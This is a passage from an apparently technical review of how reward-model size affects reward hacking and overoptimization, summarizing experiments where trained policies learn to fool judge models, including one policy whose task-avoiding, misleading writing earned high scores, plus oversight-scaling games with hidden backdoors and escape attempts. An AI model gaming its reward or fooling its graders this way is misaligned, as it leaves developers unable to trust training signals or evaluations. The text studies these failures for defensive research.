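Now let the rater be larger, with errors half the size of the training judge's. In general, an error of 2 points appears to the rater as

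$$2\rho\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_T},$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of the rater's and the training judge's errors. With $\rho$ still at 0.8, the larger rater would report a gain of 0.8 points. So its greater accuracy helps, but doesn't remove the problem. A rater no more accurate than the training judge, but built differently enough for $\rho$ to be 0.2, would report only 0.4 points. It would do worse than the larger rater on an ordinary test and still be better at exposing this policy.

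The calculation probably oversimplifies, because the policy's answers are not a random sample. Training has selected them for the training judge's errors. Two models might agree on most ordinary answers but disagree on these, or the reverse. Researchers have to measure $\rho$ for real pairs of models, ideally on answers from trained policies.

A larger training judge can still reward wrong answers if it shares errors with the policy. For example, if the policy adds up a column of figures wrongly, the judge may tend to make the same mistake. The policy can then earn full marks for some of its ordinary mistakes without finding an exploit. A larger model from the same family might make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones won't necessarily differ from the policy's.

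### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still be a poor source of reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the judge's scores differ little across the answers a policy is likely to write.

Suppose two judges score four answers, listed here from worst to best. The first gives 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which ranks every pair correctly. The second gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, which gets one of the six pairs wrong but clearly separates the best answer from the worst. In basic policy-gradient training, an answer's effect on the policy depends on how far its score is above or below the average, so the first judge barely changes the policy even though it is more accurate. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement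 is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$, other things being equal. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

They also tested the idea by training a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They made a perfectly accurate judge with low variance by compressing the gold standard's scores without changing their order. This judge had a reward variance of 0.11, while five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. True quality rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate judge than under less accurate ones.

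After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy does harm, because there were so few judges and one was built to be accurate and slow. A measure that combined accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because under an inaccurate judge true quality levels off sooner and may start to fall.

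Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the judge. A strict judge might give nearly all of a small model's essays the lowest grade, yet give a stronger model's essays a range of grades. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the judge that produced the largest true gain differed from policy to policy. One of the four gave the most widely spread scores for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match. A ranking of judges that ignores the policy therefore can't be fully reliable, and a larger judge could be worse for training a particular small model.

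How serious this is depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which would undo a uniform squeeze like the one in the experiment but would also magnify any noise in scores that are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues report that their practical conclusions also hold for GRPO. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice for that method.

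*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same Princeton group, proves for a simplified kind of policy that misgrading an answer the policy hardly ever writes makes almost no difference to learning. Some errors even speed up learning. If a policy writes mediocre answers much more often than excellent ones, rewarding the mediocre answers can keep it writing them for a long time, so a judge that wrongly gives them low scores may help it improve faster. Some of the errors a larger judge avoids might therefore have been harmless or useful, and a higher score on a fixed test wouldn't show this.

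However, the result about rare answers holds only for a limited amount of training. The longer the run, the rarer an answer must be at the start before its misgrading can be ignored, and in the proof this threshold falls exponentially with training time. An overrated answer too rare to appear in any test set could still matter by the end of a long run.

### The gap account and the judge account

None of these arguments settles whether the speed of reward hacking depends on the judge's lead over the policy (the gap account) or on the judge's own ability (the judge account). Kenton and colleagues lean towards the gap account, writing that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The gap account is plausible if hacking takes skill, since a more capable policy may write more convincing wrong answers and try more kinds of tricks.

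The judge account is plausible if hacking takes little skill. In that case, the judge accepts some wrong answers before training begins, the policy writes a few of them by chance, and the updates make them more frequent. A more capable policy would then have little advantage, and hacking would depend mainly on how many of the wrong answers the policy can produce would get past the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The policy then learned to exploit the judge sooner. Both accounts predict this result, because the policy stayed the same.

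Wang cites a mathematical model of oversight as support for the gap account. In Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, oversight is a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, as chess players do, and the guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ is the guard's rating at the game and $E_H$ the opponent's. A guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of the time. A model's rating at the game depends on its general ability. It stays flat until the model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and is flat again once the model has mastered the game. If grading works like this, enlarging a judge brings no benefit while it is still hopeless at the task or after it has mastered it.

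On the rising stretch, the outcome depends on

$$E_H - E_G = c + m_H g_H - m_G g_G,$$

where $g_H$ and $g_G$ are the general abilities of opponent and guard, $m_H$ and $m_G$ are the slopes of their lines, and $c$ is a constant. If the slopes are equal, only the gap $g_H - g_G$ matters, as the gap account holds. If the opponent's slope is zero, only the guard's ability matters, which is the judge account. The model can therefore accommodate either account, and the slopes decide between them.

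Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes for four games and found that they differed widely. When one model hid backdoors in programs and another looked for them, the hiding model's rating rose faster with general ability than the searching model's. In debates between two models in front of a judge, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. That resembles the judge account, but it partly results from the format, in which the debaters oppose each other and one always argues for the right answer. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt to 51.7% in debate, where a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

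These games are a loose guide to reward hacking, because the researchers prompted existing models to play each role and didn't train the opponents against the guards. They left RLHF for future work, and the slopes could be quite different for a policy under training.

To test the two accounts, Wang compared a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge had the larger lead over its policy, in both relative size and measured skill, but the larger judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The smaller judge should have lasted at least as long before its policy learned to fool it if the gap account were right, and the larger judge should have lasted longer if the judge account were right. The larger judge lasted longer, but Wang's twelve combinations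 of policy and judge were too few to separate the two accounts statistically.

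## Simulations in which a fixed model plays the human

To measure how much a larger judge helps, a researcher has to know how good a policy's answers really are at dozens of points in a training run, and then repeat the run with judges of other sizes. Paying people for that many ratings would cost too much, so several of the most systematic studies of judge size put a model in the place of the people. Their design has four steps:

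1. The researchers choose a large judge and freeze it. This gold model supplies the gold standard in place of people.
2. The gold model compares pairs of answers, and smaller judges learn to predict its choices.
3. A policy trains against one of the smaller judges, or best-of-$n$ picks answers by that judge's scores. The gold model has no influence on this step.
4. The gold model scores the answers that come out.

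Each run produces two curves, one for the training judge's score and one for the gold score, so researchers can see any overoptimization. Gold scores require only compute, so researchers can also vary the judge's size while holding everything else fixed.

### The first experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in 2022. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and their judges were smaller models of the same GPT-3 type, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They dropped two even smaller judges that did little better than chance. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the judges learned from 90,000 of them. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, so the judges ranged from 1/400 to 2.5 times the policy's size.

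One of their best-of-$n$ examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a judge with 12 million parameters. Out of ten answers, the judge picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48, where 0 is the average for the starting policy. Out of a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which the judge scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34, so choosing from more answers had produced a worse one. Results for a single prompt vary a lot, but the gold score averaged over many prompts rose smoothly and then fell as $n$ increased.

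### The curves and their peak

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the averaged gold score $R$, measured from the starting policy. Both use the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as the distance the policy has moved. For best-of-$n$,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce it as the policy moves further from its starting point. Their values differ between the two methods.

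The researchers found these formulas by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fitted the data, not by deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of a run, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The formula for reinforcement learning shows what a change in $\beta$ is worth. At the peak the slope is zero:

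$$\alpha - \beta \log d^* - \beta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1.$$

Putting this back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

$$R(d^*) = d^*\left(\alpha - \beta\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)\right) = \beta d^*.$$

For example, when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to about 20 nats. The table shows both curves over the course of the run.

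| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, $\beta = 0.5$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every judge, while $\beta$ fell as the judge grew. A larger judge therefore made almost no difference early in training but a large difference later, as in the right-hand column. This may explain why small judges did as well as large ones in OpenAI's preliminary runs for InstructGPT, if those runs stopped early enough. Developers have less reason to pay for a large judge when they plan a short run.

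The coefficient $\beta$ fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the judge's size. If that continued, each doubling would help more than the last. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak beyond 100 nats and raise it to 3.1. But the decline has to slow at some point, because $\beta$ would otherwise reach zero and overoptimization would disappear.

Later studies support the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate judge. GPT-4's preferences served as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fit about as well as the formula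 and put the peak in a different place.

The same rise and fall appears with judges that follow rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, although the training judge's score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

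When Gao and colleagues trained a 12-million-parameter judge on more comparisons, gold scores rose and overoptimization shrank, much as they did with a larger judge. Below about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did barely better than chance. Larger judges didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past this threshold, though the researchers note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup. Above the threshold, larger judges generally made better use of extra data. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, whereas training once on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

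The experiment also gives some early evidence on whether hacking depends on the judge's ability or on its lead over the policy. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy gained less from training because it started better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner.

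Results were similar with a judge of 3 billion parameters, which is two and a half times the size of the smaller policy and half the size of the larger one. The pattern hardly changed between the two policies, which favors the judge account over the gap account. But the evidence covers only two policies, both too weak for the adversarial tricks where a policy's ability would be most likely to matter.

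These researchers likened the KL penalty to stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the judge's score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, observed this with policies and judges of 1 to 2 billion parameters. In one run under a mild penalty, the gold score levelled off around step 370 of 600, while the judge's score kept rising. The share of the judge's reported gain that the gold model did not confirm grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% by the end. The penalty probably prevented a collapse, since a looser one let the gold score fall slightly. But a developer who could see only the judge's score would have believed that the policy was still improving.

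In the same study, the share of unconfirmed gain depended more on the policy than on which of two equally accurate judges was used to train it. With the two judges, the share was 41% and 43% for a policy built from Qwen3, and 61% and 66% for a weaker one built from Llama 3.2. Under a simple version of the gap account, the more capable policy should instead have fooled its judge more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker policy could make less real improvement, so more of its gain came from the judge's errors.

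A developer can also replace the judge partway through, training a new one on fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers. If $k$ judges each cover an equal part of the distance, and if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same for each of them, the formula becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Solving for the peak again shows that it is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, a single replacement would raise the peak from 1.36 to 2.72, a bigger improvement than cutting $\beta$ to 0.4. This is surely too optimistic. Gao and colleagues offered it as an untested deduction, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time. Even so, a developer choosing between a much larger judge and a second round of labels should seriously consider the second round.

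### How far more comparisons can take a judge

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, a gap that grows very slowly with $m$.

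Two limits follow from this. A policy that may move only $K$ nats from its starting point can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so they carry no information about which of the remaining answers are good. The gain in true quality therefore can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the judge's errors. The KL divergence a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

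Adding data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the ceiling by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 judges with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained the judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest judge, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The fit was looser but still good when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

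The rule fitted all three sizes of judge, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. So returns to data are slow even for a larger judge, at least up to 4 billion parameters. The formula has no term for the judge's size because the ceiling applies even to an ideal judge that uses all the information in the comparisons. On this view, a larger judge can get closer to the ceiling but can't exceed it.

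That conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody can tell how good an answer is unless it appeared in the comparisons, which is plainly false for language models. A judge trained on a large part of the internet can assess a new answer partly from what it learned there, and a larger judge has probably learned more. The formula describes only what the comparisons contribute, and the judge's prior knowledge adds to that, so the formula isn't evidence that size is unimportant. The experiments also only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a policy, so they don't cover answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

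Wang and colleagues' results suggest that extra training data for the judge is still well worth having in the range where many developers work. They used best-of-64 sampling and averaged over nine combinations of policy and judge. With judges trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the gain in the judge's score was not reflected in the gold model's score. This share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

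### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, asked whether a judge keeps getting more useful as it grows larger than the policy. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using generative Qwen3 judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers built the gold model by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each pair written for the same prompt, to pick the story with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. They then trained the judges on the gold model's choices for another set of about 21,800 pairs. They trained the policies with online DPO for about 460 steps, in which the policy wrote two stories per prompt and the judge compared them. Afterwards, the gold model compared stories from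 different checkpoints, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the results.

Each judge has two versions, one that gives its verdict directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The table shows the highest rating that each of the six best combinations reached.

| Policy | Judge | Highest gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B, direct answer | 1736 |
| 4B | 14B, direct answer | 1719 |
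| 4B | 8B, direct answer | 1549 |
| 4B | 8B, reasoning | 1507 |
| 4B | 4B, direct answer | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B, reasoning | 1451 |

With direct-answer judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the judge grew to more than three times the policy's size. Moving from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's score by 231 points, so the gold model would prefer the story from the policy trained with the larger judge about 79% of the time. Doubling the policy's size while keeping the small judge produced about the same gain. For a developer with many users, the large judge is the better choice because only the policy has to run after training.

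In the trend the researchers fitted to all the direct-answer runs, doubling the judge's size adds 136 points and doubling the policy's size adds 176. These averages are less reliable than their precision suggests, because each combination was run only once and the gold model both chose the best checkpoints and rated them.

Reasoning judges followed a less regular pattern, with the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly ahead of the 14-billion one. One of their results fits the gap account better than anything in the original experiment. With a 4-billion reasoning judge, the gold scores of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Larger policies seemed to stop benefiting from the judge sooner. With the direct-answer judge of the same size, however, the 4-billion and 8-billion policies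 both peaked after step 400.

These results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues partly because that study located the peak by KL divergence, while the peaks here are measured in training steps. But the newer policies are also far more capable than GPT-3, and a relation between policy ability and hacking could well have appeared since 2022. One run per policy isn't enough to decide.

A separate sweep varied how tightly DPO held the policy to its starting point. The loosest of the five settings produced the highest gold ratings, so at least with that direct-answer judge, the policies had not moved far enough from it for overoptimization to outweigh the benefits of training.

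### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the judges that were more accurate on a fixed test usually trained worse policies. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the direct-answer judges did on pairs of human-written stories. Yet in seven of the eight settings matched for size, all but the one with the smallest policy, the policy trained with the direct-answer judge reached a higher peak. The average advantage over all eight settings was 126 points. In five of the eight, the difference remained after resampling the comparisons, but resampling doesn't account for how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

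Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one run where both models had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating dropped from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the training judge kept rising.

Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, the most accurate one did not train the best policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. The later version may have become more specialized in judging the kind of human-written story it was trained on, but nobody has tested that explanation.

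In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters learned from about 164,000 of these scores. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

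Every policy trained with a direct-answer judge ended up severely reward hacking, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, as in the original experiment. With reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising to the end of training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, it still declined, though less than with a direct-answer judge of the same size.

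The gold model's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then sharply. When the researchers read one policy's answers, they found that it had learned a way of writing that avoided the task and misled the gold model into giving high scores. Warnings in the gold model's instructions didn't help. The same answers did very well on a public writing benchmark with GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, as the judge. The policy had been trained with the reasoning judge, and the simulation counted the result as a success because the gold model played the human.

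The Meta and Yale team also varied how the judges learned, which helps explain why the two studies disagree. The table compares five of their judges. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold model on a fixed test | Policy's gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct answer | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, direct answer, with rubrics written by the gold model | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
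| 8B, reasoning, rewarded only for the right score | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, copied from the gold model's medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the next judge on average |
| 8B, reasoning, copied from the gold model's long reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The second judge was larger than the last one and agreed slightly more with the gold model, but the scores of policies trained against it still collapsed when the gold model graded them. The third and fourth judges were the same size and agreed equally with the gold model, yet their results differed. Unlike the others, the successful judges had first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning.

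Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only by rewarding correct verdicts. When the Meta and Yale team did the same, their reasoning judges lost their advantage too. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the two studies testing different kinds of reasoning judge. Raychev and colleagues did try training a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the judge that learned from rewards. They could not use their gold model's reasoning, because that model gives verdicts without writing any.

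One study's gold model reasons and the other's answers directly, and in each study the judges that worked the same way as the gold model did better. They may have done better only because they were closer to the model marking the results, including in its mistakes. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. They suggest comparing the gold model with its version from before fine-tuning, on both human-written stories and the policies' stories, but haven't done it.

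Other differences could also matter. The Meta and Yale policies made their sudden gains only after step 700, and the story-writing runs stopped around step 460, so a similar change might have come with more training. The Meta and Yale study also used GRPO and a broad range of instructions, while the story-writing study used online DPO. A useful next experiment would be to train the same policy against each kind of judge and score the results with two gold models, one that reasons and one that doesn't.

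Neither study yet shows that reasoning makes a judge more robust in the sense that matters to developers. Their agreement about judge size is more informative. In both studies, larger direct-answer judges led to higher peaks, but a decline still followed when the runs were long enough.

### What a learned gold standard cannot show

A judge can differ from people because it differs from the gold model or because the gold model differs from people. A simulation measures only the first difference. If a judge were a perfect copy of its gold model, the simulation would show no overoptimization, however badly the gold model judged. Gao and colleagues call the unmeasured difference between the gold model and people the main limitation of their work.

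The paper's riddle is a real example of the missing part. Out of 30,000 answers, the small judge picked one about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the correct answer, "A sponge". The experiment defines quality by the gold model's score, so it counts the pothole answer as better than the correct one.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Raychev and colleagues, the judges and the gold model came from the same family, so a larger judge was both more capable and more similar to the gold model. Some of the larger judges' advantage may come from this similarity, which wouldn't help a judge trained on real people's choices. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because larger direct-answer judges also raised the peak in the Meta and Yale study, where the gold model came from another company.

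Every judge in these simulations was also smaller than its gold model, so the simulations give no evidence about judges that are more capable than the source of their labels, as when a developer trains a frontier model on the choices of hired raters.

Researchers can check a gold model against other models. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models from different families, whose scores correlated at 0.925, and found that judges from two other families agreed with the average on 85% to 87% of test pairs. This protects well against one model's quirks, but not against a preference that all the models share. Agreement on ordinary answers also may not carry over to a trained policy's answers.

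To check the trained policies, Raychev and colleagues gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from a policy trained by a direct-answer judge and one from a policy trained by a reasoning judge. It preferred the direct-answer story in 42 pairs, close to an even split, so the check gave no independent support for the gold model's clear preference. The stories had also become very similar. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94% began with the same line. The gold model compared two stories at a time, so it could not penalize a policy for writing almost the same opening for every prompt.

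Reading the answers is still the most direct check. The Meta and Yale researchers discovered their policy's exploit by reading about a hundred of its outputs, after both the training judge and the gold model had given the policy high scores.

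## Training experiments with checkable answers

In a simulation, a policy that misleads both the training judge and the gold model counts as a success. Mathematics problems avoid this problem because each has a known answer. Researchers withhold that answer from the judge, which must decide whether a solution looks right, much as it would with an essay. A program then compares the solution's final answer with the known one, so researchers can track how many wrong solutions the judge accepts throughout training.

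The count is nearly exact. To check the program, Wang and an AI agent read 300 solutions that the judges had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that 17 were right. In each of the 17, another number followed the answer. For example, the program read "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. The program also checks only the final answer, so it accepts solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

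A developer who had the answers would use them as the reward and wouldn't need a judge. The experiments are therefore useful only to the extent that judges' errors on mathematics resemble their errors on tasks without an answer key. They may resemble each other only loosely, because a judge can catch a wrong sum by redoing it but can't check a poem that way.

### Twelve combinations of policy and judge

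Wang's two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Both were first trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The smaller policy could then solve 33% of 200 test problems and the larger 61%. The judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo-2 families. The smaller policy trained against seven judges and the larger against five, with two to four runs for each of the twelve combinations. The runs lasted 150 to 250 steps and used no KL penalty.

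Some judges are more lenient than others before training starts, so a plain count of accepted errors would mix leniency with hacking. Wang therefore gave each judge a passing score that 80% of the starting policy's right answers reached. If $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that reach this score before training and $F$ is the share at some later point, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

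$h$ is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, so $h$ rose to $0.31/0.84$, or 0.37.

Each run's onset is the first step at which $h$ reaches a set level, either 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for a second five-step window. Its plateau is the value of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

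The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Onset ($h = 0.3$) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | Step 14 | 0.98 |
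| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | Step 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | Step 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | Step 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | Step 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | Step 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | Step 17 | 0.85 |

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. The Qwen judges give the clearest evidence, because the two Llama judges came from different releases, as did the two OLMo judges, so each of those pairs may differ in more than size. Across families, size predicted the plateau poorly. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size.

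A larger judge reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't make the policy better at arithmetic. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the small policy's accuracy on the test problems started and ended at 33%. It fell to 25% under the 3-billion judge, 9% under the 1.5-billion judge and 2% under the smallest OLMo judge. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the twelve combinations.

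To find out whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with a reward based on the correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points on 500 test problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so it could have improved in the same training time with a better reward. The 0.5-billion policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The short training may therefore explain why the smaller policy didn't improve under the judges, but it can't explain that policy's large losses, which didn't happen when the reward was correct.

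Accuracy on the training answers rose early in eleven of the twelve combinations, which would have misled a developer who watched nothing else. The policy chose each word partly by chance during training, but always took the most probable word in the main test. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy was up 23 points when it chose partly by chance, but only 3.5 points, again within the margin of error, when it took the most probable words. It had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. The same thing happened when the reward was based on the right answers, so it isn't itself a sign of hacking.

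The wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes in them. Of 220 that Wang and the agent read, 127 first went wrong in the plan (by leaving out a step, for example), 54 in the arithmetic, and 28 by misreading a quantity. In nearly every combination, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't, so the policies weren't fooling the judges by writing longer answers.

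### Whether the judge's ability or its lead matters more

Across the twelve combinations, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training tended to have lower plateaus. The rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. This favours the judge account, in which the judge's own ability determines how far a policy can exploit it. For the gap account, in which its lead over the policy matters, Wang defined the lead as

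$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{a}{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy before training. For the 0.5-billion policy and the 3-billion judge, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. The gap's correlation with the plateau was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance to distinguish between the accounts. Comparison A is the one already described, and comparison B repeats it with smaller judges. All the judges are Qwen2.5 models.

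| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Gap | AUC | Onset ($h = 0.3$) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | 3B | 6.3 times | 2.40 | 0.84 | Step 17 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | 7B | 4.9 times | 1.49 | 0.87 | Step 45 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3.1 times | 1.76 | 0.74 | Step 14 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 2.0 times | 0.99 | 0.81 | Step 23 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was exploited sooner and to a greater extent, contrary to the gap account. In comparison A, it was exploited 2.6 times sooner with the onset set at $h = 0.3$, and 3.5 times sooner at $h = 0.5$, the level fixed in advance. The 2.6 figure is more reliable because $h = 0.5$ is just above the 7-billion judge's plateau. Small policies change faster, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. The small policy had moved only 5 to 7 nats from its starting point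 when it reached $h = 0.3$, while the larger policy had moved 14 to 16.

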